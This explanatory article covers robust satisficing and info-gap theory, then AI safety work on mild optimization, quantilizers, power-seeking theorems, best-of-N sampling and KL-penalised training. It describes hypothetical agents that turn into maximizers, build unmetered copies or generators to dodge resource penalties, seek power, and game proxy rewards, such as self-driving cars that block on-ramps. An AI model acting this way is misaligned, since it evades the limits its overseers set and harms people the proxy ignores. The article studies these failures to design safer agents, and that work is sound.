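In a simulated portfolio of ten stocks, Long and colleagues limited the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to 10% of capital. The portfolio optimized on 30 past observations had a true average loss of 25% in those cases. Across a range of targets, robust satisficing gave better combinations of return and risk on new data than robust optimization did. The advantage persisted in some tests with 300 observations but largely disappeared when the limit on losses was loose. In a second simulation, with 20 stores and five past observations of demand, robust satisficing had lower costs both on average and in bad cases. Its results also changed more smoothly as the target varied than robust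 optimization's results did as r varied.

These tests used new data from the same distribution as the historical data. They are good evidence that the method helps when samples are small, but weaker evidence about what happens when conditions change. Sim, Tang and colleagues (2025) combine the method with statistical prediction in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*. In a preprint of that paper, they report significant improvements over their benchmarks, particularly when data are limited.

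### Info-gap theory and its critics

Info-gap decision theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is a version of robust satisficing that does not use probabilities. It starts with a best estimate and increasingly large sets of possible errors around it. A plan's robustness is the largest error size up to which it meets the target in every case. The decision maker picks the most robust plan.

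Suppose the managers have only a demand forecast, under which A earns 320 and B earns 310. Each percentage point by which demand falls below the forecast reduces A's earnings by 20 and B's by 5. A still meets a target of 300 if demand falls short by up to (320 − 300)/20 = 1 point, and B does if it falls short by up to (310 − 300)/5 = 2 points. These are the same numbers as in the P model, with sensitivity to error in place of the standard deviation. But neither plan meets a target of 330 even if the forecast is right, so info-gap theory gives no reason to gamble on A.

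Long and colleagues also give a version of their model for a single estimate, and it can disagree with info-gap theory. If demand can fall at most 4 points below the forecast, the results are:

| Target | Error A tolerates | Error B tolerates | Fragility of A | Fragility of B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 308 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 17 | 4.5 |

At a target of 308, A ranks higher under info-gap theory because it can withstand a slightly larger error before missing the target, but B ranks higher under the fragility measure because it misses by much less when the error is large. With demand 4 points below the forecast, A falls 68 short of the target and B only 18.

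The applied mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that info-gap theory is a poor guide under severe uncertainty, the situation for which Ben-Haim recommends it. If the estimate may be wildly wrong, a plan's robustness near the estimate is weak evidence of how the plan performs elsewhere. Suppose a firm estimates demand at 100 units but thinks it could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. One plan meets the firm's target only if demand is between 80 and 120, while another meets it unless demand is between 110 and 120. A firm following info-gap theory would choose the first plan because it tolerates an error of 20 rather than 10, even though the second succeeds over almost the whole range.

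Sniedovich also argues that the method is a form of maximin, the long-established rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Whether or not he is right, the example is a serious problem for anyone who distrusts the estimate. It matters less if large errors are much rarer than small ones, but a user who claims this is relying on probabilities.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) raises that concern about a different form of robust satisficing, which analysts use with the RAND Corporation's tools for long-term policy. It asks whether the rule seems plausible only because people implicitly assign probabilities to the scenarios. A plan that succeeds in 90 of 100 scenarios sounds safer than one that succeeds in 60, but it may not be if the 10 in which it fails are by far the most likely.

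### Capped pay-offs and required probabilities

Maximizing the chance of reaching a target and requiring a fixed chance can look almost the same, but they create different incentives. Simon's two-valued pay-off, 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it, is capped, but its expected value is

- 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success)

Anyone who maximizes this expected pay-off prefers a 99% chance of success to 98%, and 99.9% to 99%. The cap removes the incentive to exceed the target, but the incentive to make success more certain remains until its probability reaches 1. An AI agent with this pay-off could have a reason to keep working after it had very probably succeeded.

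Suppose the managers have chosen plan B with a target of 300. They can buy a safeguard that costs 2 and halves the standard deviation, leaving a mean of 308 and a standard deviation of 2.5. This raises the chance of success from 97.7% to 99.93%, so under the P model they would buy it. A second safeguard with the same effect costs another 2 and raises the chance to about 99.9999%, so they would buy that too. If they had only required a 95% chance of success, plan B would already have met the requirement, and they would have had no reason to buy either safeguard.

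The fixed requirement removes this incentive only if the managers do not optimize something else subject to it. Suppose they can mix the two plans, whose profits rise and fall together, and they maximize expected profit while keeping the 95% requirement. They would then shift about 12% of the plan from B to A, which raises expected profit from 310 to 311.2 and lowers the chance of reaching 300 from 97.7% to the required 95%.

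## Why a satisficing AI agent may still optimize hard

An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching a target has a reason to keep working after it has very probably succeeded, as the plant's managers did when they bought a second safeguard. AI safety researchers want to avoid this in systems far more capable than a production planner. Their aim, which they call mild optimization, is to build an AI that achieves a task without searching for ever more extreme ways to score higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, rather than filling the galaxy with pink cars or working to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

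An agent with a small task may not optimize mildly. If its task is to paint one car, it could still go to enormous lengths to make sure the car is painted.

Mild optimization also differs from low impact, which means changing little else in the world. An agent told to paint the car with minimal side effects might search as hard for ways to shrink those effects as another agent would for ways to make more pink cars. If its measure of side effects has a flaw, a hard search is likely to find it. A mild optimizer, in contrast, might come across an easy plan with huge side effects and adopt it. Yudkowsky therefore regards the three properties as complementary.

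### A utility of 1 for a pink car

The simplest way to limit the agent's goal is to use Simon's two-valued pay-off, with a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent then gains nothing from making more than one car pink, but it still ranks a 0.9999 chance of at least one pink car above a 0.999 chance, however many more resources that takes.

Suppose that painting the car once gives a 0.999 chance of success, and that each further inspection halves the remaining chance of failure. Ten inspections reduce that chance to about one in a million, and an eleventh halves it again, so the agent never has a reason to stop. If every plan has an alternative that uses a little more energy and is slightly more likely to succeed, the agent will use all the energy it can get.

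### Accepting any plan above 0.95

A threshold satisficer accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, which permits mild optimization but doesn't require it. If its task is to paint a car, it may stop after painting the car once, because that is already good enough. But a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes, even if it involves covering a continent with paint factories.

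The agent's behavior then depends on how it chooses among the plans that pass. Suppose it can list 1,000 of them and only ten are ordinary ways to paint a car. If it picks one at random, it has a 1% chance of choosing an ordinary plan. If it examines the ordinary plans first and takes the first that passes, as Simon's searcher would, it will choose one of them. In that case the order of search makes the agent safe, and the threshold only determines when the search stops.

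Similarly, when a goal program has low targets, the solver chooses among tied plans for reasons unrelated to the managers' preferences. The risk is greater for an AI agent because many computations include a step that could just as easily select the highest-ranking option as any other acceptable one. One proposed answer, the quantilizer, specifies how to choose at random instead of leaving the method of selection open.

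### Satisficers that build maximizers

A capable agent might be able to rewrite its own code or build another agent. One plan that passes the 0.95 threshold may then be to create a maximizer and let it paint the car.

A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it can approve a successor that uses the same rule, and reflectively stable if the agent will approve only such successors. According to *reflective stability*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer may also approve a maximizer that it expects to meet the threshold. By contrast, the goal of making paperclips is reflectively stable in an agent that cares about nothing else, because such an agent only tries to build other agents with the same goal.

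The researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, makes a stronger claim. His argument starts from an inequality about two agents that differ only in their decision rule, where U is the utility and E its expected value:

- E(U, if the agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if the agent satisfices U)

Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that meets its target. It could instead turn itself into a maximizer, which always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and so could carry out that strategy or a better one. If rewriting itself is easier than working out the strategy's details, the satisficer can meet its target more easily this way. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers rule out every variant of this self-modification. He allows one exception, for situations where other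 agents penalize maximizers.

The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer, but not that the satisficer prefers it. Several commenters made this objection, arguing that an agent has no incentive to change if it already expects to meet its target. Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not be enough to meet the target.

A reader called BruceyB supplied a case where it isn't. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer, she will accept the 9, because it meets her target. Before the toss she therefore expects

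- ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

If she turns herself into a maximizer, she will refuse the 9, and her expectation rises to

- ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the rewrite meets her target. But the example works only if the target is just beyond what her usual behavior achieves. With a target of 8.5, she could stay as she was. She could also meet the original target with a much smaller change, such as a binding promise to refuse the first offer, or by choosing a complete strategy before the toss and keeping to it. Armstrong took this last option as further support, because a satisficer that plans this way already acts like a maximizer here. Another commenter noted that such a satisficer would still differ from a maximizer whenever several strategies met the target.

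A satisficer could also be dangerous without modifying itself, because it could build a separate maximizer to gather resources. The maximizer might keep running after the satisficer had reached its target. The satisficer evaluates this plan only by U, so it ignores any damage that U doesn't measure.

### An upper bound as well as a lower one

An obvious remedy for a satisficer that accepts too much is to add a maximum. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a commenter proposed an agent whose utility is 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would not become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would push the expected number far above 11.

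This blocks one kind of successor, but not others. A machine that goes to any lengths to ensure that there are exactly ten paperclips also keeps the expected number within the range. The upper bound can even give the agent a reason to interfere with people. If they are about to make 20 paperclips on their own, the agent has to stop them from making that many.

Bounds on an expected number also permit strange gambles. Another commenter imagined a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, which is within the bounds of 8 and 11, although the agent will almost certainly produce nothing. A designer can exclude this gamble by capping the number of paperclips that count before taking the average. With a cap of 9, the gamble is worth only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, far less than making nine paperclips. But an agent that maximizes this capped average has the same flaw as the one with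 a utility of 1 for a pink car. It can never be certain that it has made nine paperclips, so it has a reason to keep counting them.

Armstrong answered the proposal by distinguishing two kinds of agent that people call satisficers. He wrote that an agent that accepts any sufficiently high expected utility tends to become a maximizer, and that an agent with a bounded utility function is already a maximizer.

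Someone in the thread asked whether the agent could instead promise never to let its expected utility fall below the threshold. The reply was that the agent might then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because its expected utility could never fall without new information.

A suggestion closer to goal programming was to give the agent many targets. Maximizing one quantity can ruin another, so targets for hundreds of things people care about would make it harder for the agent to neglect the rest. One reply was that two targets reduce to one. If the agent needs E(U₁) > N₁ and E(U₂) > N₂, it can instead require that E(min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)) > 0.

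This single target is stricter than the original pair. Suppose a coin toss decides which surplus is 3 and which is −1. Each surplus averages 1, so the plan meets both original targets on average, but the smaller surplus is always −1, so the plan misses the single target. The reply is still right that combining targets does not remove the problem of choosing among plans that pass. The commenter's point holds in a narrower sense, because adding targets leaves fewer quantities out.

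### Counting utility functions

A theorem by Turner and colleagues showed that most reward functions, in a particular sense of "most", make it optimal for an agent to stay alive and keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends this result to agents that don't optimize, including satisficers.

Their introductory example uses the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and immediately be killed by a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of the six and a fruit has it in the other four, so a maximizer dies in two cases and stays alive in four.

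The general result concerns two sets of outcomes, A and B, and a decision rule with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some reshuffling of the parameter turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B. In Pac-Man, swapping the utility of death with that of either the cherry or the apple does this.

If n such reshufflings exist and never lead to the same setting twice, then among all the reshuffled versions of any setting, at least n times as many favor B as favor A. This is because each setting that favors A has n partners that favor B, and no two settings share a partner.

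The theorem covers maximizers, minimizers and agents that choose better options with higher probability. It also covers agents that sample a few options and take the best, quantilizers that treat all options as equally likely beforehand, and satisficers that choose at random among the options above a threshold. More generally, it applies to any decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided B contains n copies of A. An agent that makes the same choice regardless of its utility function is not retargetable.

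For the six assignments in Pac-Man, three of these rules give the following results:

| Rule | Fruit more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely | Average chance of survival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximizer | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Random choice | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The satisficer accepts any outcome worth at least 3, so it accepts the two worth 10 and 5. If death is worth 0, it accepts both fruits and survives. Otherwise it accepts death and one fruit, and is equally likely to choose either. A caption in the paper gives two thirds as the share of assignments that favor a fruit under every rule illustrated, but the satisficer's share is one third. The theorem still holds because no assignment favors death.

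Over the six assignments, each outcome receives each utility equally often, so any rule that depends only on utilities chooses each outcome a third of the time on average. The agent tends to survive because two of the three outcomes require survival, not because it tries hard to get a high score. Making the agent less ambitious therefore doesn't weaken this tendency. But an agent that picks outcomes at random shows the same tendency, so the theorem isn't evidence that satisficers optimize hard.

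Having more options is not always enough. The larger set must contain copies of the smaller one, meaning that relabeling the outcomes turns the smaller set's options into options in the larger set. Suppose that one option gives outcome A for certain, and two others are gambles between B and C, one with a 70% chance of B and the other with a 70% chance of C. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to the three outcomes, and the certain option is best in four of them, although there are twice as many gambles.

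### From the count to trained systems

Applying this theorem to a real AI system requires an assumption about where the system's goals come from. The theorem gives every reshuffling of a utility function the same weight, but designers and training processes don't produce goals by reshuffling. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results do not prove that people will build misaligned agents that seek power. They add that the results are not concerning if the AI's aims match people's interests, and do not apply if its decisions are not retargetable.

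What the reshuffling can change also matters. For example, a game character might have five possible first moves and die unless it moves down. If training can redirect the agent only among first moves, most ways of redirecting it lead to death, since four of the five moves do. But most final outcomes require survival, so if training can redirect the agent among those, most ways of redirecting it lead it to move down.

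In the paper's main example, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, whether changing the rewards can redirect an agent depends on the agent's ability. An older learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards could not redirect it to outcomes elsewhere. Go-Explore, which explores much better, probably can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to redirect, and that advanced agents trained with most reward functions will therefore tend to seek power. They also note that an agent may not end up with the goals its reward function describes.

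In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticizes the earlier theorem and expects many of his remarks to apply to its successors. He points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on reshuffled versions of them. Most reshufflings would make the agent avoid shutdown, but that is little evidence of what it will do unless it could easily have ended up with any of those values.

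Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeler describes shutdown. In the earlier theorem, shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either agents really would tend to go there, which gives designers an easy fix, or they would treat those near-identical states much like a single shutdown state, in which case we can infer little about their behavior from the number of states.

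The same change reverses the Pac-Man result. If the modeler splits death into ten outcomes that differ only in a trivial detail, and all twelve outcomes have different utilities, a maximizer dies in five times as many assignments as it survives. Anyone who predicts behavior from the count has to explain why training would treat the listed outcomes as interchangeable.

Thorstad's other objection is that, although keeping one's options open is useful for many goals, it doesn't follow that an agent would go as far as disempowering humanity to do so. People find money useful, but most wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. This answers the claim that an agent will seek power just because power is useful. It is less reassuring about an agent whose utility depends only on whether a car is pink, because that agent has no other concerns to hold it back.

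### Charging for resources

Defenders of satisficing reply that no sensible engineer would build an agent without such concerns, and that the simplest way to add one is to penalize the agent for the resources it uses. Suppose the pink-car agent's score is its chance of success minus 0.00001 for each inspection. The sixth inspection raises the chance of success by about 0.000016, which is more than the penalty. The seventh would raise it by only about 0.000008, so the agent stops after six. With a penalty of 0.001 per inspection, it wouldn't make any.

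A controller for a street lamp could work in the same way. Its score would be highest when the light is within a serviceable range, would count only the next five years, and would include a penalty that rises ever more steeply with the resources used. The controller might take precautions against a broken sensor if they used few resources, but it would have no reason to guard against an asteroid. People reason similarly about food: becoming a dictator might make dinner more certain, but going to a shop is far easier. One commenter on Armstrong's post added that trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and might fail, so a satisficer might do better to make modest demands.

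The argument from food assumes that extreme plans require a lot of the agent's resources or put it at risk, which may not be true for a very capable agent. An agent might also try such a plan because it underestimates the difficulty.

The cost term needs to cover everything the agent devotes to its goal. If it covers only electricity from the grid, the lamp controller can improve its score by buying a generator, perhaps with money made on the stock market. If it covers only the controller's own consumption, a copy without the meter can do the work without adding to the measured cost. Counting the copy's consumption and the money as resources would prevent both, if the agent can't tamper with the measurement.

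The penalty for using resources also has to be about the right size. With a penalty of 10⁻¹² per inspection, the pink-car agent would make 29 inspections instead of six. The agent now maximizes success minus the penalty, so it stops when another inspection would add less to success than the penalty subtracts, not when its result is good enough. Harms that use none of the penalized resources are still left out of the calculation, as the breakdown cost was in the plant. For example, the agent will use a solvent that saves it one inspection even if the solvent poisons the street's water supply.

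## Quantilization, or choosing at random among the better options

A threshold satisficer may choose an ordinary plan or a catastrophic one, depending on how it selects among the plans that meet its threshold. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which specifies how to select. Its designers supply a base distribution, a probability distribution over actions that they consider acceptably safe, such as what people usually do. The quantilizer ranks actions by expected score, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and picks one at random, weighted by its base probability.

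With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the top tenth. With q = 1, it copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the base distribution could produce. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, describes the idea as a formalization of satisficing and the resulting agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

### The guarantee and its proof

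Write D(a) for the probability of an action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so dividing by q makes the probabilities within it add up to 1. An action inside the top fraction therefore has Q(a) = D(a)/q, and an action outside it has Q(a) = 0. If the boundary cuts through an action, only part of its probability counts. For every action, then,

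- Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be a cost that the score leaves out. It can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

- Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. The designers only have to believe that the average harm under the base distribution is small, without knowing what the harm is or which actions cause it.

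Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee for every possible non-negative cost has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. Suppose a rule chooses some action a with a probability above D(a)/q. If that action alone is costly, the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times the base average, which breaks the guarantee. Any rule that keeps the guarantee must therefore choose each action with a probability of at most D(a)/q. Within that limit, a rule gets the highest expected score by giving the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

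This optimality depends on knowing nothing about the cost. Managers who knew that their machines start to fail above 90 hours could do better by excluding plans that exceed that limit.

### The plant's past plans

Suppose the plant from the earlier sections has a record of 200 past plans, which serves as the base distribution. Four of them were (20, 60), the profit-maximizing plan, and each led to the breakdown cost of 100 that the managers' model omits. Another 16 were (10, 70), which earns 340, and 180 were (10, 60), which earns 300. Neither causes breakdowns, so the average breakdown cost per plan is 4 × 100/200 = 2.

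With q = 0.1, the managers pick at random from the 20 most profitable plans in the record. All four costly plans are among them, so the chance of picking one rises from 2% to 20%, and the expected cost rises from 2 to 20. This is the largest increase the guarantee allows.

| q | Plans to pick from | Expected profit in the model | Expected breakdown cost | Profit after that cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
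| 1 | 200 | 304.4 | 2 | 302.4 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 322 | 10 | 312 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 344 | 20 | 324 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 348 | 40 | 308 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 360 | 100 | 260 |

At q = 0.02, only the four costly plans are left, so the managers do no better than by maximizing profit. At q = 0.1, they do better than by maximizing or by copying past plans. They could find this value without knowing about breakdowns if they correctly assumed that hidden costs average at most 2. The guaranteed profit would then be the profit in the model minus 2/q, and this difference is highest at q = 0.1.

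The parameter q is a share of past behavior, not a margin below the top score, and this difference affects the outcome. If the managers instead picked at random among all plans within 5% of the highest profit in the record, only (20, 60) would qualify, and they would incur the full breakdown cost.

### A satisficer that draws from the base distribution

Suppose that Simon's searcher finds options by drawing them one at a time from the base distribution, and that a share s of the distribution meets its threshold. The chance that it accepts a particular passing action on the first draw is D(a). The chance that it rejects the first draw and accepts that action on the second is (1 − s)D(a), and so on. These chances add up to

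- D(a) × (1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + …) = D(a)/s

The satisficer is therefore a quantilizer with q = s. In the plant, a satisficer with a threshold of 340 accepts the top 20 plans, so it gives the same result as q = 0.1 and takes ten draws on average. Ties are an exception. No threshold matches q = 0.05, because the cut-off would fall among the 16 identical plans.

This explains why the order of search mattered so much for the car-painting agent. If it sampled plans in proportion to how often human painters use them, it would almost always choose an ordinary one.

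A quantilizer's designer sets q and accepts whatever score results, whereas a satisficer's designer sets the score, and q then depends on how hard that score is to reach. Rising aspirations of the kind Simon described would therefore weaken the guarantee without anyone deciding to. If the plant's managers raise their aspiration from 340 to 350, q falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and the expected breakdown cost rises from 20 to 100. At 361 they would never stop drawing, because no past plan earned that much.

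The cap also partly addresses the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work. A quantilizer might do so too, but the probability is at most 1/q times what it is under the base distribution. MIRI therefore argues that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is highly unusual under the base distribution.

### Where a safe base distribution would come from

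The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. A uniform distribution over all possible plans is easy to specify but unsafe, since most of those plans might be ones no person would consider. Designers therefore want something close to human behavior, but they have only a finite record of it and usually have to train a model to imitate that record. If the model makes a harmful action three times as likely as it is among people, the limit on expected harm becomes 3/q times the human average. If the model sometimes produces a harmful action that people never take, the expected harm has no limit relative to the human average.

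People can also change their behavior in response to the rule. Suppose a school hires a teacher at random from the top tenth of applicants, ranked by their pupils' test scores. This works well if only a few applicants taught to the test. Once applicants know the rule, more of them may teach to the test, and then the record of past applicants no longer describes the current ones.

Rare disasters are a problem even when the record is accurate. Suppose one human plan in a million causes a disaster and scores very highly. At q = 0.001, the chance of choosing a disastrous plan can rise to one in a thousand. An agent that made one choice a day at that rate would cause a disaster about every three years on average.

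The opposite difficulty is that good outcomes may be too rare. If one plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will almost certainly choose a competent but ordinary research plan. Finding the cure reliably requires a q of about one in a billion, which lets the expected hidden harm rise a billionfold. If the agent finds plans by sampling, it also needs about a billion draws.

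Designers can partly avoid this by choosing tasks on which ordinary actions already score well. For example, they could ask for one paperclip, cap the score at one, and leave wire and pliers within the agent's reach. Many harmless plans would then score well, so q could be large. This approach helps only with tasks that people already know how to do.

If sampling is too slow, designers could train the agent against an opponent that bets, at fixed odds, on whether an action came from the agent or from the base distribution. The opponent profits from any action that the agent takes much more often than the base distribution would, which discourages the agent from taking it. The agent could search for good actions directly, but the guarantee would depend on how well the opponent learned to spot unusual actions.

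### Many choices in a row

The limit of 1/q applies to a single choice. Suppose the plant's machines fail permanently only if the plant uses the plan (20, 60) three weeks in a row. If the managers draw each week's plan independently from the record, the chance of this is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If they quantilize each week with q = 0.1, the chance is 0.2³, or 8 in a thousand. The plan is ten times as likely each week, so the three-week sequence is 1,000 times as likely.

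The managers could keep the factor at 10 by quantilizing once over whole three-week sequences, but an example from Taylor shows that this can lower the average score. An agent chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, and its score is their sum. The base distribution makes all numbers equally likely, and q = 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately, it picks two numbers above 0.875. Its average score is 1.875, but the expected hidden cost can rise 64-fold. If it quantilizes over pairs, it picks at random among the pairs with a sum of at least 1.5. Its average score is then about 1.67, but the expected hidden cost can rise at most eightfold.

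Separate choices are much safer if the hidden costs add up. Ordinary breakdowns cost an average of 2 a week under past plans and at most 20 a week at q = 0.1, so the total over three weeks rises at most tenfold. It is dangerous to assume that costs add up when they don't. Taylor imagines an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base distribution. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. An AI whose trades form a harmful program makes each trade only twice as likely as the coin toss would. But random trades would almost never produce that program, so the AI has made this harm vastly more likely.

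Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to sequential decisions with additive costs. Her model is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The hidden cost is an unknown penalty in the reward, and its expected total under the base policy has a known limit. The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result.

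Kosoy proved that this policy never needs to depend on how the agent reached the current state. If the value of future rewards shrinks by a constant factor each step, the policy can also be the same at every step. She gave an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder here than ordinary optimization. But a penalty on states can represent the harm done by the program only if the states include the other computer's file, not just the share price.

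### When copying people is safer

The guarantee assumes that hidden effects are never beneficial. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption. In its model, an action's true value is its score plus a hidden effect that may be good or bad. The designers know only that hidden effects average no worse than −k under human demonstrations. For the plant's past plans, k is 2.

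Carey's theorems then give the following guaranteed profits, which depend on how large the hidden losses and benefits can be:

| Possible hidden effect of a plan | Copying past plans | Quantilizing, q = 0.1 | Maximizing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A loss of any size | 302.4 | 324 | 260 |
| A loss of any size or a benefit of up to 10 | 302.4 | 234 | −230 |
| A loss of up to 100 or a benefit of any size | 302.4 | 244 | 260 |
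| A loss or a benefit of any size | 302.4 | none | none |

The second row shows how fragile the guarantee is. If the 180 plans below the top tenth each had a hidden benefit of 10, the top 20 could each have a hidden loss of 110 and the average across all 200 would still be no worse than −2. A quantilizer that picks only from the top 20 would incur the losses without getting any of the benefits. Taylor raised the same concern about ordinary human actions, whose long-run effects may be very good or very bad but roughly cancel out on average.

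Carey proves that when losses have a limit but benefits do not, no strategy has a better guarantee than both copying and maximizing. In the third row, quantilizing is worse than either. When neither losses nor benefits have a limit, only an exact copy of human behavior has any guarantee.

Quantilizing may not be worthwhile even when hidden effects can only be losses. Moving from q = 1 to q = 0.1 raises the possible hidden loss by 9k, so the score has to rise by more than that. In the plant, the model's expected profit rises by 39.6 and the possible loss rises by 18. If hidden losses averaged 5 instead of 2, the possible loss would rise by 45, and copying would be safer.

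Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks in which the proxy differed from the true aim. In Mountain Car, for example, the aim was to reach the finish quickly, but the score measured how far right the car was. An agent that learned to maximize the score stayed on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish. The quantilizers were neural networks that imitated only the top-scoring human attempts. Ranking whole attempts instead of single moves avoided the multiplication of factors described above.

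The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on Mountain Car and on a pinball game, which was the only task where the theorem gave them a guarantee. Each method had five training runs and the networks were small, so these results show mainly that errors in learning can matter more than the theoretical bound.

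### Best-of-N sampling

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but developers of language models use a closely related method called best-of-N sampling. The model writes N responses to a prompt, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring response. The reward model is usually a proxy for human judgment, since developers train it to predict which responses people prefer.

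Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times the response's chance on a single draw. So best-of-N has the quantilizer's guarantee with q = 1/N, where the base distribution is the language model's own output.

Taking the best of ten draws scores lower than the quantilizer with the same guarantee, because the best draw has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of falling outside the top tenth of the base distribution. If the plant's managers drew ten past plans and took the most profitable, their expected profit in the model would be about 330 and their expected breakdown cost about 18. The net would be about 311, compared with 324 for the quantilizer with q = 0.1.

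The cap also limits the damage from errors in the reward model. Suppose the reward model's squared error averages ε² over the language model's ordinary responses. Under best-of-N, that average can rise at most N-fold, so the average error of the chosen response is at most ε√N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that this growth can happen by constructing a case in which best-of-N's choice falls short of the best achievable result by at least about 0.17 × ε√N. With ε = 0.1 and N = 100, the shortfall is at least about 0.17, and the upper limit on the average error is 1.

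### Why a limit on average divergence is weaker

Developers more often train the language model itself to score highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To keep the trained model close to the original, they usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. If P(a) is the probability of a response after training and D(a) its probability before, the divergence is

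- Σ P(a) × ln(P(a)/D(a))

KL divergence is an average over responses, so it doesn't usefully limit how much more likely any single response can become. Suppose training raises the probability of one harmful response from one in a billion to one in a hundred and slightly lowers the probability of all the others. The harmful response is now ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15. Best-of-10 sampling has a KL divergence of about 1.4, yet it cannot make any response more than ten times as likely.

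Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed when this weakness matters. If the reward model's errors are light-tailed (very large errors are extremely rare), relaxing the KL penalty can produce unlimited real improvement. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some trained models get arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original. Such a model can behave normally almost all the time but occasionally produce a response with a hugely inflated score. Kwa and colleagues found that the tails of the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, but warned that future sources of reward might differ.

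*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a different penalty. It defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking as what happens when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

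They use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the ratio P(a)/D(a) instead of its logarithm and then subtracts 1. This divergence is about 100,000 for the harmful response above and 9 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. A limit of 9 on the χ² divergence is still weaker than the quantilizer's cap, because it would let the one-in-a-billion response reach a probability of about one in 10,000, while the quantilizer would keep it below one in 100 million.

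Their theorem uses the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the gain in true reward is at least

- (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. A quantilizer's guarantee is based on the average hidden cost instead of the correlation r.

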